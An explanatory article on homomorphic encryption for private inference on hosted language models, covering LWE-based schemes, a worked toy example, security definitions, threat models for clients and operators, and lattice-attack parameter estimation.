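# What homomorphic encryption guarantees in private inference on hosted models

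## How encrypted inference works and what the schemes promise

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them first, as ordinary encryption would require. The owner encrypts the data, another party adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and the owner decrypts the result, which matches what the same calculation would have given on the unencrypted data. The idea dates from 1978, and in 2009 Craig Gentry built the first *fully* homomorphic scheme, one that can evaluate any function.

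Homomorphic encryption could let a doctor use a hosted language model to summarise a patient's history without showing it to the company that runs the model, an example given by Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*. The doctor's side is the *client*, which encrypts the input, holds the secret key and decrypts the answer. The company is the *operator*, which owns the model, and the *server* is the machine that computes on the ciphertexts. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 software frameworks that run language models on encrypted input, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimate that encrypted inference is about four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

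Homomorphic encryption keeps the client's input secret from a server that follows the protocol, as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. By itself, it does not hide the operator's weights from the client or prove that the server ran the right model. It also does not limit what the answers reveal.

### One query from start to finish

Before the first query, the client generates a secret key, s, and derives from it a set of public *evaluation keys*, which the server needs to multiply, shift and refresh ciphertexts. The client sends these keys to the server once and keeps s to itself.

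To ask a question, the client splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Existing systems assume the client does this on its own device, as Lim and colleagues note, so the client needs a copy of the operator's embedding table. It then packs the numbers into vectors and encrypts them. In CKKS, the scheme most such systems use, one ciphertext can typically hold 32,768 numbers.

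The server now runs the network. Its weights stay unencrypted, so a linear layer only requires multiplying ciphertexts by known numbers and adding the results. Attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, takes more computation because both factors of each product come from the client's input and are therefore encrypted. Functions such as softmax are harder still, since no finite number of additions and multiplications computes them exactly.

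At the end the server holds an encrypted list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and sends it back. The client decrypts the scores and picks the next token. For a longer answer, it encrypts that token and starts another round. The server can instead pick the token under encryption, and Lim and colleagues describe several methods for that.

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports running the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on eight consumer graphics cards, with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds, and each output token took 33 seconds. Only the last 128 tokens of the prompt were encrypted, so the encryption's guarantees applied only to those. The server read the rest, up to 3,968 tokens, in the clear, on the assumption that the sensitive part of a prompt comes last and the earlier context is harmless.

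### Noisy equations

The security of these schemes rests on one kind of problem, called *learning with errors* (LWE). Take a secret list s of n whole numbers and a modulus q, at which all arithmetic wraps around as the hours do on a clock. Someone publishes a random list of coefficients a together with b = a·s + e, where e is a small random error, and repeats this many times with the same s but fresh a and e. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues) defines two versions of the problem. In *search* LWE, the task is to find s. In *decision* LWE, the task is to tell whether the published numbers came from some secret s or are uniformly random.

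Without the errors, both versions would be easy to solve, since Gaussian elimination solves n equations in n unknowns. Patton and Schwabe (2025) begin their tutorial on lattice cryptography, *Prepping for post-quantum*, with such an error-free protocol and warn that it is not secure. With the errors, elimination fails because each time the solver multiplies one equation and subtracts it from another, the errors grow, and they soon cover the whole range from 0 to q.

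*Ring-LWE* replaces the lists with polynomials that have N coefficients, where N is the *ring degree*, and adds the rule that X to the power N equals −1, which keeps every product down to N coefficients. One pair (a, b) of polynomials represents N equations and takes 2N numbers to store, while N ordinary LWE equations would take about N². The pair takes less storage because the N rows of coefficients are shifted copies of one another, apart from the signs. This structure might also help an attacker, but Bossuat and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to exploit it.

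On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* lists variants of Ring-LWE among them. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found the method falls far short of breaking two US encryption and signature standards built on related problems. But the method improves relative to older ones as the problems get larger, and homomorphic encryption uses far larger polynomials than those standards do, so the panel's finding does not necessarily apply to it.

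### Encryption, with numbers

To encrypt a message polynomial m, the client draws a random polynomial a and a small error polynomial e and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = −a·s + m + e (mod q).

Whoever holds s can cancel the first term:

b + a·s = m + e.

The secret s usually has coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 only. Papers differ over which half of the pair carries the minus sign, but the two conventions are equivalent. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) puts it on a. Decryption returns m + e instead of m, so the client must encode the message so that it survives a small error. One way is to multiply the message by a large number Δ before encrypting, then divide by Δ and round after decrypting.

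In a toy version, let N = 2, so every polynomial has the form u + vX and X² = −1. Let q = 1000, so wrapping around means keeping the last three digits. Messages are digits from 0 to 9, and Δ = 100. The secret is s = 1 − X, which is easy to multiply by: (u + vX)(1 − X) = (u + v) + (v − u)X.

To encrypt x = 3 + 2X, the client draws a = 417 + 862X and an error e = 2 − X. Then a·s = 1279 + 445X, which wraps to 279 + 445X, so −a·s wraps to 721 + 555X. Adding the scaled message 300 + 200X and the error gives 1023 + 754X, which wraps to b = 23 + 754X. To decrypt, the client adds a·s back and gets 302 + 199X. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives the scaled message 300 + 200X, and so x = 3 + 2X. The noise is 2 in the first coefficient and −1 in the second. The table adds a second message, y = 1 + 4X, and three things a server could do with the ciphertexts.

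| Ciphertext | a | b | b + a·s | Rounds to | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 417 + 862X | 23 + 754X | 302 + 199X | 3 + 2X | 2, −1 |
| y | 138 + 305X | 658 + 231X | 101 + 398X | 1 + 4X | 1, −2 |
| x + y | 555 + 167X | 681 + 985X | 403 + 597X | 4 + 6X | 3, −3 |
| 3·x | 251 + 586X | 69 + 262X | 906 + 597X | 9 + 6X | 6, −3 |
| 3·3·3·x | 259 + 274X | 621 + 358X | 154 + 373X | 2 + 4X | 54, −27 |

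The server computes the last three rows without s. It adds the a's and the b's, or multiplies both by its weight 3, and the client decrypts the right sum and the right product. Adding x and y also adds their noise, and multiplying x by 3 triples its noise. In the last row, the server has multiplied by 3 three times. The noise in the first coefficient has reached 54, past the halfway mark of 50, so the client reads 2 instead of the correct digit 1 (27 times 3 is 81, which wraps to 1) and gets no error message.

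The toy example is not secure, because an attacker could try all nine possible secrets with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. Real systems use ring degrees in the tens of thousands and a modulus hundreds of digits long.

### Multiplying ciphertexts, and running out of room

Multiplying two ciphertexts together is more awkward than multiplying by a known weight. The product of two decryption formulas is

(b + a·s)(b′ + a′·s) = bb′ + (ab′ + a′b)·s + aa′·s².

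The server can compute bb′, ab′ + a′b and aa′, but the client would now need s² as well as s to decrypt, and higher powers after each further multiplication. The server uses an evaluation key to remove the s² term. This key encrypts P·s² under s, where P is a large number, as the pair (α, −α·s + P·s² + ε). The server multiplies both halves by aa′ and divides by P, which leaves an ordinary encryption of aa′·s² under s with extra noise of roughly aa′·ε/P. This noise is small because P is large. The server then adds the result to the other two terms. Matrix multiplication also requires frequent shifts of the numbers inside a ciphertext, and each shift distance needs a similar key.

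The product also has the wrong scale. Both factors carried Δ, so it carries Δ², and the server has to divide one Δ out again. In CKKS, the server divides the modulus by Δ at the same time. Each multiplication, including multiplication by a plain weight, therefore uses up part of the modulus, called a *level*. A larger starting modulus provides more levels, but for a given ring degree it also makes the Ring-LWE problem easier, so security limits the number of levels. One sample setting that Bossuat and colleagues list for the BFV scheme allows ten multiplications in a row. The main part of a single softmax in the system of Park and colleagues takes eight levels, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with a softmax.

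Gentry's answer, *bootstrapping*, was to have the server decrypt the ciphertext under encryption. Decryption is itself a calculation, b + a·s followed by some cleanup, so the server can perform it homomorphically if the client supplies an encryption of s. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message with room for further computation. This works only if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption and still have room for more operations. Bootstrapping also takes a lot of computation, and Lim and colleagues write that it often accounts for most of the computation in running a language model under encryption.

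### Four schemes

Nearly all current practice uses BGV, BFV, CKKS or TFHE, which are all built on LWE or Ring-LWE. The first three names are their inventors' initials, and TFHE stands for fully homomorphic encryption over the torus. The schemes differ mainly in where they put the message relative to the noise.

| Scheme | What it encrypts | What b + a·s contains | Nonlinear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
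| BGV | vectors of whole numbers modulo t, exactly | m + t·e | polynomials modulo t |
| BFV | vectors of whole numbers modulo t, exactly | Δ·m + e | polynomials modulo t |
| CKKS | vectors of real or complex numbers, approximately | Δ·m + e, with e left in the answer | polynomial approximations |
| TFHE | usually one message of a few bits, exactly | Δ·m + e | table lookup during bootstrapping |

The toy example was a simplified version of BFV. BGV would store the digit 3 with noise 2 as 3 + 10·2 = 23 and recover it by reading the last digit, so the noise sits above the message instead of below it. In both schemes, the client removes the noise completely as long as it has not grown too large.

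CKKS leaves the noise in the decrypted result. A CKKS client that decrypted a ciphertext to 302 + 199X would divide by 100 and read the numbers as 3.02 and 1.99. The scheme treats encryption noise as part of the rounding error, so the client accepts slightly inaccurate answers. Such errors would be unacceptable in a bank balance, which is why Ballandras, Bootland and colleagues (2026) choose TFHE for encrypted blockchains in *TFHE, ZHEnith and Nexus*.

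Neural networks can tolerate small CKKS errors. Park and colleagues simulated CKKS-style errors in two Llama models on unencrypted data and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. With errors of about 2⁻¹², perplexity was the same as at ordinary 16-bit precision, 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. With errors of about 2⁻⁹, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose to 6.33.

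That tolerance, together with the thousands of numbers in each ciphertext, is why CKKS has become the main scheme for encrypted machine learning. A single multiplication acts on a whole vector at once, and neural networks consist largely of long vectors multiplied by weights. However, the server has to express every computation as a polynomial. A softmax, for example, requires exponentials and a division, and Lim and colleagues give the usual method for both. For the exponential, the server computes (1 + x/2ᵏ) and squares the result k times, with k equal to 7 or 8. For the reciprocal of a number c, it starts with a guess z and repeatedly replaces it with z·(2 − c·z) until the guess is good enough. Each of these steps uses up levels.

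Polynomials also become inaccurate outside the range they were fitted to, and language models produce outliers. Park and colleagues saw inputs of up to 2,244 to one normalisation step in Llama-2-7B. They reduced the maximum to 7.65 without retraining by putting a few fixed tokens before the prompt. Other teams replace the original functions with simpler ones and retrain the model. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

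Bootstrapping in CKKS restores the modulus but does not reduce the noise, which stays the same or rises slightly. Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, calls it modulus bootstrapping to distinguish it from bootstrapping that reduces noise. When the modulus has shrunk to a small q₀, the server treats the same numbers as residues modulo a large Q. Decryption would now give the message m plus noise e plus some unknown multiple of q₀. To remove that multiple, the server evaluates a polynomial approximation of a sine with period q₀. A sine is almost a straight line near zero, so the message comes through nearly unchanged. The procedure is designed for values between −1 and 1 and loses precision quickly outside that range.

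TFHE works the other way round. Its bootstrapping is fast, reduces the noise, and evaluates a function in the same pass. The server writes a table of the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial. It then multiplies that polynomial, under encryption, by a power of X that depends on the encrypted message. Multiplying by a power of X moves the coefficients along, so the entry for this particular message ends up in first place, and the server extracts it without finding out how far the table moved. The noise in the output comes from the evaluation keys and no longer from the input. (Because X to the power N is −1, entries that pass the end of the polynomial come back with the opposite sign, and implementations commonly give up half of the message space to avoid this.)

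A lookup table can hold any function, including jumps and comparisons that polynomials approximate badly. The UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation recommends TFHE for operations such as comparisons and sorting. But TFHE carries only one small number per ciphertext, so it is a poor fit for matrices with millions of weights and better suited to small networks with low-precision numbers. BGV and BFV handle linear layers well but have no efficient way to round, which a network calculating in whole numbers needs to do after nearly every layer. In March 2026 DESILO (2026), a Korean company, announced a scheme by Gentry and Yongwoo Lee built around encrypted matrix multiplication, though its announcement gives no speeds.

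### What "learns nothing" means

Cryptographers define secrecy by a game. A referee generates a secret key, gives the attacker any public material, and secretly flips a coin. The attacker submits as many pairs of equal-length messages as it likes. For each pair, the referee returns an encryption of the first message if the coin came up heads, or the second if it came up tails. The attacker then guesses how the coin landed. A scheme has *IND-CPA* security (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack) if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

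In this game, the attacker can write both prompts itself, such as one about a patient with cancer and one about a healthy patient, and still fail to tell their encryptions apart. A server that has to guess an unknown prompt has much less information.

If decision Ring-LWE is hard, the encryption is IND-CPA secure. An encryption of m consists of a random polynomial a and the polynomial −a·s + e + m. The hardness assumption means that nobody can efficiently distinguish the pair (a, −a·s + e) from a pair of uniformly random polynomials. An efficient attacker therefore cannot notice if −a·s + e is replaced with a random polynomial r. The sum r + m is uniformly random whatever m is, just as a random digit plus 3, wrapped at 10, is still a random digit. After the replacement, the ciphertext contains no information about the message, and the attacker can only guess. The replacement works for both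 the left and the right message, so an attacker who wins the real game with some advantage can be used to solve decision Ring-LWE with at least half that advantage.

The server learns nothing from the computation itself, because it makes every intermediate ciphertext and the encrypted answer from ciphertexts it already had, public keys and its own weights. If analyzing the encrypted answer revealed the input, the attacker in the security game could run the same computation and win.

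The messages in each pair must have equal length because encryption does not hide length. The number of ciphertexts a server receives can reveal the prompt's approximate length. A client can prevent this by padding every prompt to a fixed size, which requires extra computation.

Stronger definitions let the attacker request decryptions of ciphertexts it chooses. No homomorphic scheme can meet the strongest of them, which lets the attacker submit anything except the challenge ciphertext itself. As Bossuat and colleagues explain, the attacker can add an encryption of zero to the challenge, which makes a different ciphertext with the same content, and ask for its decryption. The standard for homomorphic encryption has therefore been IND-CPA, in which the attacker never sees anything that the client has decrypted.

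### Keys encrypted under themselves

The argument from Ring-LWE has a gap because it assumes the server holds only ciphertexts. The server also holds the evaluation keys, which are encryptions under s of s², of shifted versions of s, or of s itself. In the security game, the attacker may choose any message it can write down, but it cannot write down s, so the game does not cover these keys. The proof fails at the step that replaces −a·s + e with random numbers, because the attacker must also receive convincing evaluation keys, and s is not available to make them.

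A scheme can pass the IND-CPA test and still become insecure once someone publishes an encryption of its secret key. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *SoK*, describe a scheme that encrypts every message normally except the secret key, which it outputs in the clear. It passes the test because the attacker cannot find the key in order to submit it, but publishing an encryption of the key reveals the key itself. The scheme is contrived, but researchers have since built subtler ones with the same defect.

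*Circular security* is the assumption that a scheme stays IND-CPA secure when the attacker also receives encryptions of the key under itself. Part of this needs no extra assumption. If (a, b) is an encryption of zero, with b = −a·s + e, then adding 1 to a turns it into an encryption of s, because decryption now gives b + (a + 1)·s = s + e. Anyone can do this without knowing s, so publishing the result doesn't weaken security. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan prove a version of this linear case from LWE alone. Multiplication keys contain encryptions of s², for which no similar method is known. For that case, the two state a conjecture, quadratic circular LWE, and show that the security of several well-known schemes follows from it.

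More than a decade after Gentry's construction, they write, the security of these schemes still depends on assuming circular security. They also think the assumption has had too little scrutiny. Cryptographers usually test a new assumption by publishing challenge instances for others to break, but nobody had done so for this one. Other researchers had proposed similar-looking assumptions for hiding the workings of programs, and attacks broke those assumptions soon after they appeared. The paper's own results do not apply directly to Ring-LWE, where the keys for shifting numbers inside a ciphertext add a kind of circular information that plain LWE does not have. For the schemes that run neural networks, circular security is therefore an extra assumption that has been tested less than Ring-LWE itself.

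A client can avoid this assumption by generating a chain of secret keys and publishing evaluation keys that encrypt each secret key under the next, so that no key encrypts itself. The security proof starts at the end of the chain. No ciphertext contains the last secret key, so encryptions under it can be replaced with random numbers, and then the same holds for the key before it. Each stage of the computation needs a new set of evaluation keys. This is possible in principle because a neural network has a known number of layers, but in practice designers prefer a single set of keys, which works for any depth, and accept the assumption.

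### Following the protocol

A *semi-honest* (or *honest-but-curious*) party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees. A *malicious* party may do anything. Ballandras and colleagues describe the usual model in their TFHE specification, in which whoever encrypts does so correctly, the server evaluates the right function, and everyone fully trusts whoever decrypts.

The secrecy of a single query does not depend much on the server behaving honestly. If a malicious server runs a different model or a meaningless computation on the client's ciphertexts, the client gets a wrong answer, but the server gets only more ciphertexts, which the IND-CPA argument covers. The risk comes from the client's reaction to the decrypted result. If the client complains about a garbled answer, retries, or passes on the decrypted text, the server learns something that depends on the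 secret key s, about a ciphertext it may have crafted for that purpose. Bossuat and colleagues report attacks of this general kind, using decrypted results, on all the schemes in the table above.

Even when both sides follow the protocol, the server can learn how long an answer is by counting the rounds if the client decrypts each token and stops asking when the answer is complete. Choosing tokens on the server under encryption, for a fixed number of rounds, would prevent this leak but require more computation.

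If Ring-LWE is hard and publishing the evaluation keys is safe, the basic guarantee is that a server learns nothing about the input except its size, provided it follows the protocol and never sees a decrypted result. "Nothing" here means nothing that an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power could extract.

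## Writing down who must be protected from whom

Hiding the prompt from the server meets only one of the security needs in a hosted service. The doctor in the earlier example also wants the answer to come from the model she pays for, and her secret key to stay secret after a thousand queries. The operator worries that a competitor will sign up as a client to copy the model. Anyone who builds or judges such a service should first list these needs, each next to the attacker that threatens it.

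| Requirement | Attacker | Weakest attacker that can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's input and answer stay secret | the server | semi-honest |
| 2. The client's key stays secret over many queries | the server, or anyone who sees decrypted results | semi-honest if the client shares decrypted results, otherwise malicious |
| 3. The server runs the right model on the right input | the server | malicious |
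| 4. The weights stay secret | the client, and the host if the operator rents its machines | semi-honest |
| 5. The answers reveal little about the weights or the training data | the client | semi-honest |

The semi-honest category includes well-behaved companies, but also thieves who copy the server's disks and employees who read its logs, because they see what a semi-honest server sees and don't change the computation. Correct execution is in doubt only when the server is malicious or has a bug, because a semi-honest server runs the right model by definition. In the last row, the client doesn't need to break any rules, since it can ask thousands of ordinary questions and study the answers.

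The first row also needs a precise scope. The system of Park and colleagues encrypts only the end of a prompt, so a doctor who pasted the patient's name at the top of a long file would send it unencrypted. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), whose system *Cerium* runs encrypted models on several graphics cards, list what the pattern of computation can expose even when every value is encrypted, including the input size, the number of generated tokens and which model the client queried. If that model specialises in cancer, the server learns something about the patient from the choice of model alone. *Cerium*'s threat model, which states the attackers and attacks the system is supposed to withstand, excludes all of these leaks.

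### The ideal service

In an ideal service, a trusted third party would receive the input x from the client and the weights W from the operator. It would compute the model's answer, f_W(x), and send it only to the client. The client would learn nothing else about W, and the operator would learn nothing.

Real protocols have no such third party, so cryptographers ask whether the protocol leaks any more than the ideal service would. They answer this using *simulation*, which underlies the standard definitions of secure encryption and secure joint computation (Lindell, 2017, *How To Simulate It*). A party's *view* of the protocol consists of its own input, its random choices and the messages it receives. The view is *simulable* if an efficient program, called the simulator, can use only the party's input and permitted output to produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real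 one.

If a server had a method for extracting a diagnosis from real views, the method would fail on fake ones, because the simulator that produces them never had the diagnosis. The method would therefore distinguish real views from fake ones, which contradicts the definition.

The simulator for the server encrypts zeros in place of the prompt and runs the model on them. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) uses this argument for a CKKS system in which the server generates a whole answer without the client's help. Apart from its own weights, the public parameters and the evaluation keys, that server sees only the encrypted prompt and the ciphertexts it computes from it. Under IND-CPA, no efficient test can distinguish these from encryptions of zero. Because the server also sees the evaluation keys, the argument depends on circular security as well. The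 simulator needs the prompt's length and the number of tokens to generate as inputs, and the system fixes both before the run.

To show that the client learns nothing about W beyond f_W(x), a simulator must imitate the ciphertext the server returns, given only x, the client's key and f_W(x). A fresh encryption of f_W(x) would contain the right message, but the client can also use its key to inspect the noise left by the computation with W. Keeping that noise from revealing more about W requires a separate property, *circuit privacy*.

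The ideal always lists facts that both sides may know. *SecMoE* (2026), a protocol for models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, explicitly allows a corrupted client to learn the answer, the public keys, the number and size of the layers, the activation functions and the rest of the architecture, but nothing more about the weights. An operator that considers its architecture a trade secret needs a stronger guarantee.

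### Why IND-CPA settles only the first row

The attacker in the IND-CPA game matches a server trying to read a prompt. Each of the other requirements can fail completely while the encryption remains IND-CPA secure.

- **Key over time.** A client that sends decrypted answers back gives the server information that the game never provides. In the CKKS system that generates a whole answer by itself, the client avoids this by decrypting only the final output and returning nothing.
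- **Correct execution.** A server that runs the wrong model spoils the answer but still cannot read the prompt.
- **Weights.** A server attaches all its weights, unencrypted, to every reply. This ruins the operator and has no effect on the secrecy of the client's input.
- **Answers.** A model recites a training record to anyone who asks for it. Homomorphic encryption then delivers the record to the client intact.

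No real operator would attach its weights to a reply, but the example shows that a proof of the client's secrecy does not also prove the operator's. Even a protocol that perfectly imitated the trusted third party would leave the last row open, because the third party hands over f_W(x) whatever it contains. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) therefore leaves protection against model extraction to an extra mechanism such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that an output depends little on any single record.

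Systems that need several rows usually combine tools. *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025) lets a client query several models and receive only a combined answer. It hides the query with homomorphic encryption and each model's answer with *multi-party computation*, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs.

### When the operator rents its machines

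So far the operator and the server have counted as one party. But many operators rent their hardware, and its owner can then read the unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture without having to trust the other two, and the data owner wants the same for inputs and outputs. The two goals are independent and need separate designs.

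Encrypting the weights would hide them from the host, but someone has to hold the decryption key. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) notes that two early systems, CryptoNets and CryptoDL, assumed that one owner supplied both the model and the data, so one key was enough. When the model and the data have different owners, a single key can't protect both. If everything is encrypted under the client's key, a client who obtains the encrypted weights from the host can read them, and if it is encrypted under the operator's key, the operator can read the prompt.

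One alternative moves the computation to the client. The operator encrypts the model under its own key and sends it to the client, which runs it on its own unencrypted data. The client returns the encrypted output, and the operator decrypts it and sends back a plain label. *PrivDNN* (2026) says this approach perfectly preserves both model and data privacy. But it fails by the first row of the sheet, because the operator sees the answer, which may be a diagnosis.

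The other route is *multi-key* encryption, which keeps the two keys separate. Suppose the client encrypts x under its key s as (a, b), and the operator encrypts a weight w under its key t as (a′, b′). Leaving out noise and scaling, b + a·s = x and b′ + a′·t = w. The host needs their product:

(b + a·s)(b′ + a′·t) = bb′ + ab′·s + a′b·t + aa′·s·t.

With a single key, an evaluation key removed the s² term. With two keys, the term to remove contains s·t, and neither party can make an evaluation key for it without knowing the other's secret. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, by Chen, Dai and colleagues, solves this by combining one party's published evaluation key with the other party's public key. The resulting ciphertext has three parts, (c₀, c₁, c₂), and decrypting it means computing c₀ + c₁·s + c₂·t.

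Neither party can decrypt alone, so they do it jointly. The operator computes c₂·t, adds a large random error and sends the sum to the client, which adds c₀ + c₁·s and reads the answer. The operator never receives the client's share, so it does not learn the answer. Adding the large error, a technique called *noise flooding*, is essential because anyone who knew c₂ and the exact value of c₂·t could solve for t.

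Chen and colleagues tested the method on a laptop in 2019. At a ring degree of 16,384, one CKKS multiplication with its cleanup took 59 milliseconds with one key and 165 with two. Classifying a handwritten digit, with the image and model encrypted under different keys, took about 1.8 seconds. That network had three layers with weights, while a language model has billions of weights. Encrypting the model also turns every multiplication by a weight into a product of two ciphertexts, which is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying by a known number, according to *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, a blog post by Zama, which develops homomorphic encryption software.

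*Threshold* encryption uses one joint key whose secret is split among several parties. In one scenario of *slytHErin* (2023), the machines that trained a model together hold such a key, which protects both the model and the client's data. Both stay confidential as long as at least one of these machines is honest and does not take part in an improper decryption. The client therefore has to trust at least one of the model provider's machines, whereas with multi-key encryption nobody can decrypt without the client's own key. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) combines the two approaches. The model owners share a joint key, each client has its own key, and reading a result requires both.

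Encrypted weights are safe from a host that follows the protocol, but *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious host works with the client. The host converts the encrypted weights to a ciphertext under both the operator's and the client's keys and returns it instead of the answer. The operator, unaware of the swap, supplies its share of the decryption as usual, and the client reads the weights. The host and client can repeat this until they have the whole model. The operator can't inspect the result first because an honest client's answer is private.

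Their remedy is to hide test values in some positions of the client's ciphertext, where the host must apply a random function that only the operator knows. The operator releases its share for the answer only after the client shows, without revealing the answer, that the test results are right. For a model with 32,000 parameters, they calculate that a theft has a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of succeeding when the remedy uses 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity. In this arrangement the fourth row depends on the third, because the weights stay secret only if someone checks the computation.

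In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Their design instead relies on hardware-based trusted execution environments, which isolate memory even from the machine's operating system and sign a statement of which code is running.

### What published systems declare

Al Badawi and colleagues classify CKKS-based language-model systems by how they pack numbers into ciphertexts, whether they keep the original model, and which hardware and software they use. They do not classify systems by who is protected from whom, so a buyer has to check each system's own paper. The papers mostly agree on the first row and differ on the fourth.

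Some papers make narrow claims that fit what the encryption provides. *Fiona* (2026) promises to protect the client's input values and prediction from a semi-honest server. *CryptoGen* (2026) aims to keep the prompt and the generated text confidential. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the weights as public. Jayashankar and colleagues keep the weights unencrypted on the server and leave model stealing and wrong results from a malicious server out of scope.

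Others claim protection in both directions. *ROSETTA* (2026), which combines CKKS with TFHE, claims to keep both the weights and the input private when both parties are semi-honest. *ENSI* (2025) claims security against a semi-honest attacker who compromises either side. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) sets the same goal for a system built on CKKS alone and states that its security reduces to that of CKKS. This is right for the prompt but does not follow for the weights, because the security of CKKS concerns attackers without the secret key, and here the attacker is the client, who has it.

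*EncFormer* (2026) shows what a two-sided claim requires. Its protocol switches between CKKS and multi-party computation, and the client decrypts intermediate values only after random masks have hidden them. The proof builds a simulator for each component and assumes that CKKS, the multi-party computation and the conversion steps are all secure. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) also uses random masks. It explicitly does not count CKKS's approximation error as a privacy mechanism, so a designer following it cannot rely on that error to hide the weights.

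In the usual design, the client looks up its own token embeddings, so it can see some of the model's weights. *HE-LRM* (2025) points out that several earlier systems leak trained parameters this way. Its own design, for recommendation models, reveals the number of rows in each embedding table but not the contents.

Two papers on encrypted neural networks, *FHEON* (2025) and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), mention encrypting the weights as a possible extension to protect the model. This would help an operator that rents its server. An operator that runs its own server already has the weights there, but still has to worry about the client, who can study the decrypted answers. Neither these two systems nor any of the language-model systems with a declared attacker defends against a malicious party.

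Vendors' claims also need to be read row by row. Zama writes in a post that homomorphic encryption "can be used to protect both the model and the user's privacy". But it recommends that the company offering the model leave the weights unencrypted on a server it trusts, and concedes that this protection is arguably weaker than cryptography. It also warns that users could learn about the model through unlimited queries, so the company has to restrict them. In Zama's account, encryption therefore protects the user, while access control and query limits protect the model. In the post's example, a service that detects the sentiment of encrypted messages, the client runs the BERT language model on the message before encrypting it, so only the classifier that follows runs on the server.

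## Setting parameters for a chosen security level

The encryption in a service is only as strong as the Ring-LWE problem at the ring degree, modulus and noise that its software uses. Papers and vendors give this strength as a single number, most often "128-bit security". Bossuat and colleagues count an LWE problem as 128-bit secure if every algorithm that solves it needs at least about as much classical computation as a search for a 128-bit cipher key. That is around 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about ten trillion years.

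Nobody can prove that a particular LWE problem meets a chosen security level. Analysts estimate how long each known attack would take and go by the fastest, so the estimated level can fall when someone finds a better attack. The estimate covers only LWE, and circular security remains a separate assumption.

### From block size to bits

The main attacks turn the noisy equations into a *lattice*, a regular grid of points made by adding whole-number multiples of a few basis vectors, and look for an unusually short vector in it. The *dual attack* shows how this works. Write m equations in N unknowns as b = A·s + e, with one row of A for each equation. The attacker looks for a short list of whole numbers v for which w = v·A (mod q) is also short. Multiplying b by v gives

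v·b = w·s + v·e (mod q).

Every term on the right is small, so v·b is close to zero if the equations are genuine, whereas it can be anywhere between 0 and q if b is random. An attacker who can tell these cases apart has solved decision LWE.

The pairs (v, w) form a lattice with d = m + N dimensions. *Lattice reduction*, which replaces long basis vectors with shorter ones, finds a vector of length about δᵈ · q^(N/d), where δ is a number slightly above 1 that measures how good the reduction is. Using more equations shrinks the factor with q and enlarges the other. At the best choice of d, the length stays below q, and the attack succeeds, roughly when

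log₂ δ < log₂ q / (4N).

This leaves out the sizes of the secret and the errors, which hardly matter when q has hundreds of digits.

To get a smaller δ the attacker has to do more work. The standard reduction algorithm, BKZ, goes through the basis in overlapping blocks of β vectors and finds a shortest vector in each block. A larger *block size* β gives a better result, according to the formula

δ ≈ ((πβ)^(1/β) · β/(2πe))^(1/(2β−2)),

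where e is the constant 2.718. But the time needed for one block grows exponentially, as about 2^(0.292β) with the best classical method known. A *cost model* fills in the remaining factors. One widely used model puts a block at 2^(0.292β + 16.4) operations and the number of blocks at 8d.

For N = 65,536 and a modulus of 1,747 bits, the condition on δ gives δ ≈ 1.0046, which requires β of about 320. One block takes about 2¹¹⁰ operations. The best d is about 131,000, so there are 2²⁰ blocks, and the attack takes about 2¹³⁰ operations in total.

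The *primal attack* searches for the secret directly. The errors and the secret, written one after the other, form an unusually short vector in a lattice that the attacker can build from A, b and q, and a strong enough reduction finds it. At these sizes, the primal attack needs nearly the same β. *Hybrid attacks* guess part of the secret and run a primal or dual attack on the smaller problem that remains, which helps when that part is easy to guess.

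Most designers do this arithmetic with the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that takes the dimension, the modulus and the distributions of the secret and error, and estimates the cost of each attack. HomomorphicEncryption.org's *Security Guidelines* page, run by the researchers and companies who maintain the community's recommendations, calls it the most widely used tool for this. The estimate depends on which cost model the user selects. Bossuat and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on a model, and use the estimator's default, published in 2022 under the name MATZOV. Experts generally accept its refined cost for a block, but some have criticised the dual attack published with it.

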